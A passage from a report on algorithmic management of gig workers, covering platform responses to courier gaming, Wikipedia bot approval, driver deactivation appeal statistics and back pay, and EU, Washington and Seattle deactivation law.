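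Couriers for delivery platforms have even less contact with a supervisor, since they deal mostly with an app. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) held 37 interviews with 17 managers who between them had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers included data scientists, product managers and operations staff. The researchers wanted to know whether workers who resist the software inadvertently strengthen it.

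The interviews were about gaming, fraud and strikes rather than formal complaints. But a courier who turns down an order because it pays too little is also giving the platform feedback, and the managers described what they did with such feedback.

They usually began with an oddity in the data, which they might notice by luck or only after a week or two. They then guessed at the cause, decided whether to treat it as gaming, fraud or industrial protest, and chose a response, which often affected couriers who had done nothing unusual.

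| What some couriers did | What platforms did about it | Consequence for other couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected orders so that the fee would rise | Capped the fee, at £45 on one platform | They can't earn more than the cap either |
| Faked their GPS location | Updated the app and planned a code to scan at the restaurant | Closer tracking of their location |
| Swapped or duplicated accounts | Introduced regular facial recognition checks | They have to pass the checks too |
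| Marked food as delivered without delivering it | Required a two-digit code at handover | Each delivery takes a little longer |

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that platforms close the gaps workers find, so workers in effect test and debug the system without pay. The platform has changed its rules in response to what workers did, which looks like system-level correction, but the platform decided what the problem was.

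If couriers refuse an order until the fee goes up, they may be exploiting the pricing algorithm, or the original fee may have been too low for the trip. A manager who thinks they are exploiting the algorithm will cap the fee, while one who treats the refusals as a complaint about pay might raise the starting fee. The couriers have no say in which interpretation the platform adopts.

Managers looked for evidence of whether a courier had really been at a restaurant. One compared the Wi-Fi and mobile signals from the courier's phone, and another asked the restaurant whether the courier had collected the order. A courier might welcome such checks if they cleared him, but the platform started the inquiry and chose which facts to examine, so he could have been under investigation without knowing it or having a chance to add information.

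One manager said that the platform first tells a courier what he has done, then warns him, then blocks him temporarily, and finally blocks him permanently. A manager at another platform said that it blocked workers for a couple of hours as soon as it detected a suspicious signal, to make fraud unprofitable. Neither manager mentioned a chance for the worker to reply. There may have been one, but a block that short would usually end before anyone had read an appeal.

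Tighter rules may sometimes help honest couriers. One manager said that the handover code had reduced false deliveries from about 2% to 0.2%, which would be from 200 to 20 in every 10,000 orders if he was counting orders. The code might also protect a courier whose customer falsely claims that the food never arrived, because the courier could show that he had entered the code. The manager didn't mention this use, and a platform could collect the codes without letting couriers use them as evidence.

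The evidence for the new rules is fairly strong, because many of the managers had designed or operated them. The claim that workers lose room to manoeuvre over time is more speculative. Dasgupta and colleagues didn't measure couriers' earnings or freedom before and after the changes, and they acknowledge that the outcome depends on how a platform responds. Several managers also said couriers kept finding new methods, which suggests they still had some room to manoeuvre. Ten of the 17 managers had worked for the same platform, so the findings may partly reflect how that company operates.

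Performance targets influenced how much fraud a platform tolerated. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 everyone knew about fraud but nobody cared, because the business was growing. Another said that fraud teams were in constant conflict with country heads, whose targets rewarded growth. This conflict could help a courier wrongly accused of fraud if the country head wanted more couriers on the road, or hurt them if the fraud team had the final say, but neither manager described such a case.

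Individual couriers who found a loophole might earn more until the platform closed it, but a public strike could at least get them a conversation with someone who had authority over pay. A manager estimated that a strike before Valentine's Day had cost his platform about 13,000, which he called "peanuts". Platforms could limit the disruption, for example by showing customers fewer restaurants when couriers were scarce. Even so, managers worried about their reputation with investors and the public, and some said their companies talked to unions or courier representatives.

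### Wikipedia's editors and the bots that judge them

Volunteer editors on Wikipedia have had more success changing the software that checks their edits. According to *The Wisdom of Bots* (Geiger, 2016), a summary of several years of ethnographic research, Wikipedia relies on hundreds of independently run bots, which are programs that edit pages automatically. The bots tidy citations and grammar and look for spam and vandalism, which means they can undo a person's work.

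Before a bot may edit on Wikipedia, its operator needs permission from the Bot Approvals Group. Dalgali and Crowston (2020), in *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots*, describe the group as a committee of bot developers, users and editors who discuss each request until they reach a consensus. Dalgali and Crowston studied the project pages of 100 bots and found that approval was related to a bot's usefulness, the values people raised in the discussion and whether the bot ran automatically.

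An early case was HagermanBot, which added missing signatures to comments on discussion pages. reframe[Tech], drawing on Geiger's work, reports that the newly formed committee approved it in 2006. Its developer changed the program whenever a problem arose.

The stakes were higher with ClueBot, an anti-vandalism bot introduced in 2010, because it removed edits it classified as harmful and was sometimes wrong. In a paper published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and three colleagues analysed several weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders while the bot was going through approval. Because the discussions were written, the researchers could examine what people had argued at the time instead of relying on participants' memories.

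*The rise of the bot boss*, the University of Colorado Boulder's summary of the study, reports that contributors' objections led the developers to refine ClueBot's rules and limit its authority. The developers also created formal ways to challenge its judgments. Contributors couldn't change the bot themselves, but they could take their case to the committee, which went back to the developers. This gave them an authorised route to correction that Alexandru lacked, and the corrections applied to the bot's rules as well as to individual edits.

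The university also says that these efforts lowered error rates over time, but it gives no figures for the decrease. It says ClueBot was catching about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism, but a contributor can't tell from this how often the bot removed good edits. If 100 out of 1,000 edits are vandalism, a bot that catches 70 of them might wrongly remove 5 of the 900 good edits or 50, and its catch rate would be the same.

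It isn't clear which errors became rarer, because there are no separate figures for wrongly removed edits and missed vandalism. Some of the improvement may have come from better programming that would have happened without any complaints. The account of how contributors got the rules changed is therefore better supported than the claim about the results.

### What a firm may lack

The ClueBot debates took place in public. *To Automate or Not* (2024) analyzes 2,155 public pages of requests for bot approval on English Wikipedia. Editors who think a bot has treated them unfairly can look up what its developer promised and whether others have had the same trouble. Couriers usually can't do either. Dasgupta and colleagues found that platforms kept their written procedures confidential and that managers would discuss them only in interviews.

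A firm could publish its rules and a list of known faults without giving up any authority, though it would have to omit details that could help people commit fraud. It could also keep a log where workers can check whether others have made similar complaints. A warehouse picker might then learn about the slow aisle even if his manager didn't mention it.

Sharing authority is harder. On Wikipedia, a bot's author needs the consent of a committee that includes people who don't write bots. Delivery platforms also involve people with different roles when they design penalties. One manager listed lawyers, data scientists, developers and policy staff, all of whom work for the platform, but no courier representatives. A committee with couriers on it might have asked why people were rejecting orders before agreeing to cap the fee.

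Wikipedia's committee can also keep a bot from running by refusing its approval, and administrators can block a bot's account if it malfunctions. This gives a developer a reason to answer objections. At a firm, the software usually keeps running while someone considers the complaint, so delay hurts the worker more than the company. A worker panel with the power to suspend a rule would change that, but it could do real damage if it suspended a fraud check that was working. A firm might reasonably let the panel suspend only new rules, or limit each suspension to a few days while someone investigates.

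A firm that copied all of this would still face problems that Wikipedia largely avoids. An editor can usually restore a wrongly removed edit from the page's history in seconds, but a courier who gets his account back after two weeks has lost two weeks' pay. A courier who committed fraud may also have an income to regain by appealing, while a vandal gains little from arguing with a committee for weeks. The firm would therefore need a way to deal with false claims and to provide back pay for true ones.

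## Surveys and appeal records: how often workers are restored

Platforms hold the complete records of how often they correct wrong decisions but publish little from them, so most of the available counts come from unions, campaigners and organisations that help drivers appeal. In one count, about one in 20 drivers who appealed got their accounts back, while in another, nine in ten did. Much of the gap probably comes from who did the counting and which drivers they knew about.

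Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) includes a survey of 127 ride-hailing and delivery workers in Texas. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, recruited them by hiring one platform worker in each of three cities to advertise the survey online and in places where workers wait for jobs. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) analyses about 1,400 cases from a Seattle centre that helped Uber and Lyft drivers challenge deactivations. The Teamsters-affiliated Drivers Union ran the centre under a city ordinance.

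Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, gives two rival counts from New York. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund (AALDEF) analysed surveys of deactivated drivers collected by the New York Taxi Workers Alliance. The Independent Drivers Guild, which receives part of its funding from Uber and developed an appeals panel with the company, counted its own cases.

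| Source | Workers counted | Period | Appealed | Restored | Time without access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | 40 Texas workers who had ever lost an account | Survey from December 2022 to March 2023 | No figure | Nearly half said the company had cleared them | No figure |
| AALDEF | Nearly 350 deactivated New York drivers | Released October 2025 | Nearly all | Under 10%; 5% of the 154 Uber drivers who appealed | No figure |
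| Independent Drivers Guild | New York drivers whose cases it opened | One year | All | 90%, or more than 4,000 drivers | "Many" within a week |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Drivers who used the Seattle centre | July 2021 to January 2023 | All, through the centre | About 80% of those it assisted | Median of 111 days for those restored |

### Why the counts disagree

Only the Texas survey set out to reach platform workers in general, and Human Rights Watch warns that even this sample isn't representative. Human Rights Watch reads the deactivated workers' answers as a sign of a high error rate, but "nearly half" of 40 is fewer than 20 people. Recruiters in restaurants and airports mostly meet people who still have an account somewhere, so the survey probably missed many workers who had permanently lost theirs. On the other hand, more than a third of the deactivated respondents couldn't work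 out how to appeal, and some of them may have been innocent without the company ever finding out.

The two New York counts could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. The guild's figures imply that it opened more than 4,400 cases in the year and failed in about 440 of them. The survey's 95% is about 146 of 154 drivers. Those drivers could all have been among the guild's failed cases, or have lost their accounts in other years. One driver told a public hearing that he had been trying to get reinstated since 2018.

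The alliance campaigns for a law against unfair deactivation, so it is likely to hear from drivers who are still locked out. The guild hears from drivers whom its panel can help, and the panel doesn't take cases in which Uber alleges theft or assault. The guild's president suggested that fraudulent responses might explain the survey's results, and Lyft also rejected the findings. As Khafagy reports them, neither count covers lost pay.

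It is unclear what the 80% in the Seattle figure is a percentage of. According to Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report*, the centre identified 560 unwarranted deactivations in its first six months and got 140 accounts reactivated, or 25%. Many of the other cases must still have been open. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *2022 Year in Review* reports another 386 reactivated drivers. That brings the total to 526 by the end of 2022, or 37% of the 1,420 cases in the university study, although the study covered only one more month.

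The 80% therefore probably refers to a narrower group. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the share of drivers who won once they "qualified for representation". The figure can't be reconstructed exactly, because the sources also switch between drivers, accounts and cases. For a driver who had just contacted the centre, 80% would have been too optimistic an estimate of his own chances.

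### What an overturn rate of 50% can hide

Even with a clear denominator, an overturn rate is a poor measure of how many of a platform's decisions are wrong. If a platform deactivates 1,000 workers, 200 appeal, and reviewers reverse 100 of the decisions, the overturn rate is 50%, but that rate leaves out the 800 workers who did not appeal.

If the reviewers never make a mistake, 100 of the contested deactivations were wrongful and 100 were justified, but nobody has examined the other 800. The appeal figures would be the same whether the platform was wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases (10%), because all 800 were justified, or in 900 (90%), because all 800 were wrongful.

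Two less extreme platforms show how this might come about.

| | Platform A: poor first decisions | Platform B: selective appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deactivations | 500 | 125 |
| Wronged workers who appeal | 100 (20%) | 100 (80%) |
| Other workers who appeal | 100 (20%) | 100 (11%) |
| Decisions reversed | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongful deactivations left in place | 400 | 25 |

Careful review also raises the overturn rate. If Platform B told its reviewers to hurry and they then identified only 20 of the 100 wronged workers who appealed, its overturn rate would fall from 50% to 10%. The first decisions would be no better, but an outsider might well conclude that they had improved.

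In Seattle, the Drivers Union chose which deactivations to treat as unwarranted, so its cases were closer to Platform B's appeals than to a random sample. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that deactivations are largely arbitrary, though Nagaraj Rao and colleagues cite it as evidence that they are. The platforms could have been right about most of the drivers who never reached the union. The figure does suggest that the companies' own reviews missed many errors, at least among drivers who had tried those reviews first.

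The same difficulty affects the study's finding on race. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that the platforms deactivated drivers of colour and white drivers at similar rates, but that more drivers of colour got their accounts back. The researchers concluded that drivers of colour more often lost their accounts over problems that could be resolved. That may be right, but the difference could also arise if white drivers with simple problems more often resolved them directly with the company. The white drivers who came to the centre would then have had harder cases and won less often, even if the original decisions had been even-handed. Lyft's objection that the study left out its other review channels therefore has some force here.

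Wronged workers may also decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, told a worker in Austin whom Human Rights Watch calls Sandra C. that more than 10% of her deliveries were late. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60. Taking the online course that Shipt demanded seemed easier than appealing, so she took it. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing the course, and let her back only after she had taken it twice more. Because she didn't appeal the false warning about late deliveries, no overturn rate would include it.

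### Preparing an appeal in Washington State

Washington State extended Seattle's system to all its ride-hailing drivers, who are represented by the Drivers Union. When a platform deactivates a driver, it must give the driver the union's contact details. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues spent six months learning how the union's staff work before giving them a tool for estimating lost wages. Staff record the basic facts and refer the driver to a field representative, who often speaks the driver's first language. The representative interviews the driver for up to an hour about what happened and collects screenshots of messages, earnings and other evidence.

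Once the driver has signed an authorisation, the union's legal department asks the company why it deactivated him. The two sides try to settle. If they can't, the case can go to a panel that includes a neutral third party, whose decisions are binding and can include back pay. Most cases settle before that stage, according to the union's staff.

The staff depend on the platform for the reason behind the decision, and the Drivers Union complained in 2021 that companies were giving less and less detail. Often the only reason given was "violation of community guidelines", without a date or an incident. One driver from Afghanistan had asked the company repeatedly and got no clear answer. The union's attorneys then learned that the decision was based on an incident on a particular weekday. Once he knew the date, he could show that it mattered that he had been driving only at weekends, which he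 could prove, and he got his account back.

The staff also need the driver's earnings for the 12 weeks before the deactivation. They divide the total by 84 days, multiply by the number of days he has been out of work, and add 12% interest. For example, a driver who earned $12,600 in 12 weeks averaged $150 a day. If he lost 111 days, his claim would be $16,650 plus interest. If the company neither supplies earnings data nor accepts the union's, the rules set the amount at $200 a day, which would come to $22,200 for the same 111 days.

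The formula is easy to apply but can be unfair in individual cases. A driver who was ill for six of the 12 weeks would get about half of what he would normally have earned. The formula also seems generous in one respect, since as Nagaraj Rao and colleagues describe it, it makes no deduction for fuel the driver didn't have to buy.

A driver who is completely locked out of the platform can't open the earnings pages he needs for his claim. The researchers' tool, FareShare, gets the trip data through an outside company that connects to his Uber or Lyft account. It cut the time needed to collect earnings data from about 25 minutes to 2.5, and the time needed to prepare a report from two or three hours to about two minutes. During three months in early 2025, 122 users connected 178 accounts, but 35 of the accounts delivered no data. The attorneys gave up on the tool for some cases and kept collecting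 screenshots.

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues measured how much time the staff saved, not whether drivers won more often or received more money. Attorneys also used the data to check the companies' records. The researchers hadn't planned for this, but it may be the most promising result for drivers, because those with their own records don't have to rely on the company's account of where they were. In one case, location coordinates supported a trip that the company had left out.

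### Delay and lost pay

Restoring an account only partly corrects a mistake if the worker has already lost months of income. Suppose two platforms each restore 80 out of 100 wrongly deactivated drivers, one in three days and the other in 111, and neither pays compensation. A restored driver who averages $150 a day would lose $450 on the first platform and $16,650 on the second, although both platforms have the same overturn rate.

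The Seattle median of 111 days covers only drivers who were eventually reinstated, and half of them waited longer. Yoon-Hendricks reports the case of Anwar Abdella, who had driven for Uber for nearly ten years. He said that a drunk passenger attacked him after he stopped to let her be sick. Uber deactivated him in September 2022, before the police found that he wasn't at fault. With the centre's help, he got a response the following March and his account back in August, but he couldn't give rides until Uber had processed his updated documents. A count of reactivated accounts would therefore have included him before he could work again.

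An Uber spokesperson claimed that 99% of appeals are resolved within three days, according to WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation*. Steve McDougall, the courier in that article, waited several months for Uber Eats to restore him. He earned about 70% of his previous income by working overtime for his remaining app. His case could be one of the other 1%, but a company can also resolve an appeal by refusing it the same day, so the figure measures only how quickly Uber responds.

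Even a quick correction can come too late for someone without savings. Favor, a Texas delivery company, wrongly accused Lucy M. of not completing a delivery. She sent photographs and location data, and Favor restored her account after a week, but she had already fallen behind on her rent. In Human Rights Watch's survey, 44 of the 127 workers said they couldn't cover an emergency expense of $400. Futurism reports a survey by the campaign group ACRE in which nearly two-thirds of deactivated drivers fell behind on bills and 14% faced losing their homes.

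The Drivers Union told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that it had gotten more than 1,400 drivers reactivated and recovered more than $3.5 million for drivers. That is about $2,500 per reactivated driver. If these drivers had also been out of work for 111 days on average, that would be less than $23 per day.

This comparison is rough because the median comes from the earlier Seattle programme, and delays may have shortened since then. Some drivers lost their accounts because a licence had expired, and the company would owe them nothing for the time it took to renew it. The total also doesn't show how many drivers received money, so a few may have got full compensation while most got none. Still, drivers have probably recovered only a small part of the pay they lost, unless delays have become much shorter or most deactivations were justified at first.

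### Fraud, safety and paperwork

Platforms say they deactivate workers mainly to stop fraud and protect passengers. Uber told Khafagy that it had permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, largely because of fraud and safety incidents. Lyft said that unnecessary deactivations hurt its business and that it aims to deactivate drivers only to protect its community.

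Most of the Drivers Union's clients had lost their accounts for other stated reasons. The union represented 479 drivers in 2021, and its breakdown of their cases includes the following.

| Issue | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Background check | 27.4% |
| Customer complaint | 27.4% |
| Documents | 18.2% |
| Terms of service or community guidelines | 11.1% |
| Star rating | 5.6% |
| Alleged fraud | 0.6% |
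| Alleged safety violation | 0.4% |
| Alleged sexual assault | 0.2% |

Schwartz told the *Seattle Times* that over the whole study period more than half of the cases concerned "minor" matters, such as an expired licence or a scanned document when the company wanted the original. About 44% concerned passenger or vehicle safety.

These figures don't contradict Uber's. A driver with an expired licence can renew it and return, however long that takes, so he is never counted as permanently deactivated. A larger share of the drivers who stay out would then be those accused of something serious. Appeal records contain few of the most serious accusations because the agreement between Uber and the Drivers Union excludes them. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* explains that a driver can't appeal a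 deactivation that resulted from fraud, assault, harassment, discrimination or driving under the influence. The union's success rate under that agreement therefore can't show how often Uber is wrong about fraud.

The dispute may be about whether the company was right to call something fraud. A couple from Gambia had bought a new car for $50,000 so they could both drive for a ride-hailing company, which then deactivated the account for "fraudulent documents". A mechanic had written the car's year as 2021 instead of 2022. The couple uploaded a corrected inspection form and explained the mistake in the company's internal appeal, but the company replied that it didn't tolerate fraud and that its decision was final. It reversed the decision and apologized after the Drivers Union presented the evidence. If the rules exclude every case that a company calls fraud, a mistake like this might never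 reach an outside reviewer.

Customer complaints are harder to judge. Many of the 16 drivers in the focus groups for *Deactivation with and without Representation* had lost their accounts over complaints that the study describes as fabricated, retaliatory or racially biased. Abdella thought some passengers complain to get a refund. But a driver accused of harassment has an obvious reason to say the complaint was false, and an overturn rate doesn't show which drivers are telling the truth.

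In other workplaces, even managers may not know the reason for a decision. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Among those whose firms used algorithmic management, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. Managers also reported that the tools gave them more autonomy to make decisions, which doesn't suggest that most felt powerless. But the published brief gives no figure for how often they override the software. Nearly 90% said their firm had at least one safeguard, which could be anything from written guidelines to a complaint channel.

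### Records that would narrow the range

Seattle now collects some of the missing figures from companies such as DoorDash and Uber Eats under a separate ordinance for app-based workers. Since July 2025, they have had to report every quarter how many workers they deactivated and reinstated, in what categories and for how long, and give figures on challenges and legal actions (Seattle Office of Labor Standards, *Reporting Guide for Network Companies*, 2025). The city could use these reports to compare overturn rates for fraud with those for late deliveries and see whether workers in some categories hardly ever appeal.

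The reported durations will understate some lockouts, because if a worker is still locked out when the quarter ends, the company counts only the days up to that point. Someone who loses an account three weeks before the end of the quarter and gets it back a year later would appear in that quarter's report as a 21-day case. Averages calculated from these figures will be too low, and most misleading for the workers who wait longest.

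Aggregated figures also can't show whether the evidence supported a decision. For a fraud accusation, an investigator would need the location data, the payment records and the passenger's messages. For a complaint about a driver's behaviour, they would want to know whether the passenger had asked for a refund or made similar complaints about other drivers. The file should also show what the worker submitted, whether the reviewer opened it, when the worker regained access and how much the company paid. Seattle can demand more detailed samples to check the companies' reports. But it can't investigate whether a company had a permissible reason for a deactivation until June 2027, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*.

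An audit of decisions that nobody appealed would help most. In the example with 1,000 deactivations, independent reviewers could draw 100 of the 800 uncontested cases at random. If they found 10 wrongful ones, the best estimate would be 80 among the 800, for a total of 180 wrongful deactivations, or 18%. Allowing for sampling error, the plausible range would narrow from 10–90% to about 14–24%. The reviewers would have to ask the sampled workers for their side as well as read the company's files.

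## Legislation: the right to a review and the right to a correction

Drivers in Washington State can recover lost pay because state law requires ride-hailing companies to accept the decisions of an outside panel. Most laws on algorithmic management require only notice, reasons and some human involvement, and are vague about when an organisation must change a decision that turns out to be wrong.

The table compares five laws. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions of any kind. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, including the self-employed. Washington's law covers ride-hailing drivers, and Seattle's ordinance covers other app-based workers such as couriers. California's law takes effect in July 2027 and covers employees whose employer uses software to help discipline or dismiss them.

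| Step | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | Washington State | Seattle | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | General information about the logic used | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect | Notice of a possible right to appeal | 14 days' notice, with reasons and records | Written notice with the decision |
| Contact and review | Human intervention on request | Contact person, then a written reply within two weeks | Representative, informal talks, then a panel | Internal challenge and human review | Contact person, but no appeal |
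| Power to override | Not in the text, though regulators expect it | Oversight staff must have it | Panel decisions bind the company | A court, if the company refuses | Reviewer can rule out the software's output |
| Company must correct if | No express rule | The decision infringes the worker's rights | It had no just cause | The deactivation breaches the ordinance | No express duty after the decision |
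| Compensation | For damage from a breach | If the platform can't rectify, or for breaches of the Directive | Back pay | Through a lawsuit | Only through public enforcement |
| Outside enforcement | Regulators and courts | Regulators and courts | State must approve the appeals agreement | Lawsuits, and the city on procedure | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

### "Solely" automated decisions

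Under Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if it needs to for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not set out when the company must reverse the decision.

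Whether a suspended driver has these rights often depends on the word "solely" in Article 22. A company that has an employee approve every suspension can argue that the article doesn't apply. Under the guidance Wood cites, the employee's approval counts as human involvement only if he has the authority and competence to depart from the software's decision. But an employee who approves 200 suspensions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and the driver can't know what the employee did in that time. Courts and regulators have since had to decide how much involvement is enough.

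### A person must take the decision

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), avoids this problem for platforms because its rights cover decisions that an automated system takes or supports. A platform therefore can't escape them by having a person approve the decision.

Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. It has no exception for fraud or emergencies. The delivery platform that blocked couriers for a couple of hours whenever it detected a suspicious signal would apparently need a person to decide on each block.

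Article 10 doesn't specify how closely that person must examine the case. It does require platforms to employ enough staff to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override the software. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work.

This protection targets the right problem. The reviewer in the earlier example had to be 90% sure of a driver's innocence. Reducing the reviewer's loss for a wrong reinstatement from 9 to 1 would lower that threshold to 50%. But the protection doesn't remove a bonus for closed cases, which discourages careful reading. A reviewer whose manager quietly passes him over for promotion would also find it hard to prove why.

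At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating the impact of individual decisions. If a platform finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions infringed someone's rights, it must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it. The system could therefore be corrected even if no worker had complained.

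### A reply within two weeks

Under Article 11, a worker who wants to dispute a decision can ask for an explanation and discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes his account, or refuses to pay him, it must give him written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. He can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks from receiving the request to send a precise, substantiated written reply.

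The contact person must have the authority "necessary to exercise that function", but the function is to discuss and clarify the decision. The power to override it belongs to the oversight staff in Article 10. Neither article requires a platform to give both jobs to the same person, or to have the contact person pass a case on. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its text doesn't specify who carries out the review or exclude the person who made the original decision.

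Suppose a driver in a country that had adopted these rules received the same fraud warnings as Alexandru, the London driver who couldn't reach Uber's specialists because the company hadn't suspended him. The right to a review covers more than suspensions, so the driver could probably request one at once if a warning counts as a decision. The platform might argue that it doesn't, because the Directive concerns decisions that significantly affect people and he can still work. He could reply that he would lose his account after one more warning. Even if he won that argument, the person who discussed the warning with him might have no power to withdraw it.

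Article 11 also excludes "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation that roughly means people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. A self-employed cleaner who finds clients through an app might be one. If so, she would have to rely on that regulation's complaint rules instead.

### When a mistake infringes a right

The Directive requires a platform to rectify a decision that "infringes the rights of a person performing platform work". It does not require platforms to rectify a decision merely because it is incorrect, which could determine whether an innocent courier gets his account back.

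A platform might suspend a courier for faking his position because his phone reported the wrong location. If he is an employee, national law on discipline and dismissal may require a good reason, and a false accusation may not be one. If he is self-employed, he depends much more on his contract, which may let the platform suspend anyone it reasonably suspects of fraud. The platform's suspicion was reasonable, so it has arguably respected his contractual rights even though he did nothing wrong.

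A platform worker suspended over a false location record may find his best argument in data protection law. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. He can demand that the platform correct the record, and argue that the suspension also infringed his rights.

That argument works less well for a driver whose data are all correct but whose passenger confirms that the disputed trip took place. Freiesleben and colleagues ranked this kind of evidence above an error in the data, but it may be weaker under the Directive because the driver can't point to an inaccurate location or payment record. He could claim that the word "fraud" in his file is inaccurate data, but the platform would probably answer that the file records only a suspicion.

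"Rights" can reasonably be read broadly. Article 18, on redress, refers to rights "arising from this Directive", but the duty to rectify has no such limit, so it seems to cover rights from contracts, employment law and equality law. Even on a broad reading, the decision must still infringe some right, and the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether a person's innocence is enough to trigger the duty.

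Employment status matters here because a mistaken suspension could infringe more rights if the worker is an employee. The Directive creates a legal presumption that someone is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls their work, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) cites a European Commission estimate that about one in five platform workers have the wrong status. A worker who wins reclassification gains rights such as minimum pay and sick leave.

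### Two clocks and a missing fortnight's pay

The deadline for rectification is odd because it may pass before the review starts. A platform must reply within two weeks of the request, but must rectify a decision that infringes rights within two weeks of the "adoption of the decision", which most naturally means the original decision. On that reading, if a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and he requests a review on 10 March, the platform must reply by 24 March but must rectify any infringement by 15 March. If he asks on 20 March, the deadline for rectification has already passed.

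A late request surely doesn't release the platform from its duty, since the duty arises from the infringement, not the request. More likely, the platform would already be in breach. National legislators could avoid the argument by having the second deadline run from when the platform finds, or should have found, that the decision was unlawful.

If rectification isn't possible, the platform must offer adequate compensation. It is less clear what it owes a courier whose account it restores. If he usually earns €100 a day and gets his account back after 14 days, he has lost €1,400 even though the platform met the deadline. He could argue that reopening the account doesn't fully rectify the decision. He could also seek compensation under Article 18 if the platform broke a rule in the Directive, for example by letting software suspend him without a human decision. If the platform followed every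 procedural rule and acted on a reasonable suspicion, he may get nothing for the two weeks.

Article 11 has stronger requirements for correcting the system itself. Whether the platform rectifies the decision or compensates the worker, it must also take the steps needed to prevent such decisions in future, including changing the software or ending its use where appropriate. One courier's successful complaint could therefore protect other couriers affected by the same faulty location data.

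### The platform decides first

The platform itself judges whether its decision infringed anyone's rights. If it finds no infringement, it can fulfil its duty to reply by sending a well-reasoned refusal within two weeks. The worker then has to persuade someone outside the company.

The Directive requires member states to provide impartial dispute resolution and a right to redress, and to let unions and other qualified bodies take part in proceedings on workers' behalf. Courts must be able to order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential material, which could help a driver whose innocence depends on the company's trip records. But a court can do this only once proceedings have begun, and the driver may need the records to decide whether to start them.

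A second right, which could help earlier, lets workers take with them the data their work generates, including ratings and reviews. Platforms must provide free tools for this and, on request, send the data directly to a third party. The Drivers Union in Washington had to use an outside company for this.

Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 as far as they concern data protection, and can impose fines of up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Fines that large might persuade a platform to review complaints properly, but the person it suspended doesn't receive the money.

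### After 2 December 2026

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), published by EUobserver, reported that all the others had missed it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), published by 444.hu, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the Directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted only three, leaving out Lithuania. At that time, eight governments had not published a draft.

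The delay is a serious problem for workers, because a directive binds governments, and individuals generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law implements it. A courier in Berlin can't yet use Article 11 to demand a reply within two weeks. He can still rely on the GDPR, and German courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

Germany's labour ministry had not published a draft law by 28 September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). But the Bundesrat, which represents the states, asked for one that month. The Commission can now take late governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

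Passing a law quickly doesn't guarantee a good one. The Czech government has published a draft, and Szabová expects its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027 (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). According to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that the government will use it as a "Trojan horse" to weaken labour law in other sectors. Article 26 bars governments from using the Directive as grounds for reducing the protection that platform workers already have, but that clause doesn't mention workers in other sectors.

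The EU's AI Act classifies software for assigning work, monitoring workers and dismissing them as high-risk. Once its rules for such systems apply, people will be able to ask for an explanation of the software's role in a decision, but the Act gives them no right to have the decision changed.

### An outside panel in Washington

Washington's legislature instead left much of the procedure to an agreement. *WAC 296-128-99100 Deactivations* requires each ride-hailing company to agree on an appeals process with the driver resource center, the role the Drivers Union performs, and the state must approve the agreement. The center must be a non-profit that gives drivers a right to membership, and the companies may not fund, control or excessively influence its administration.

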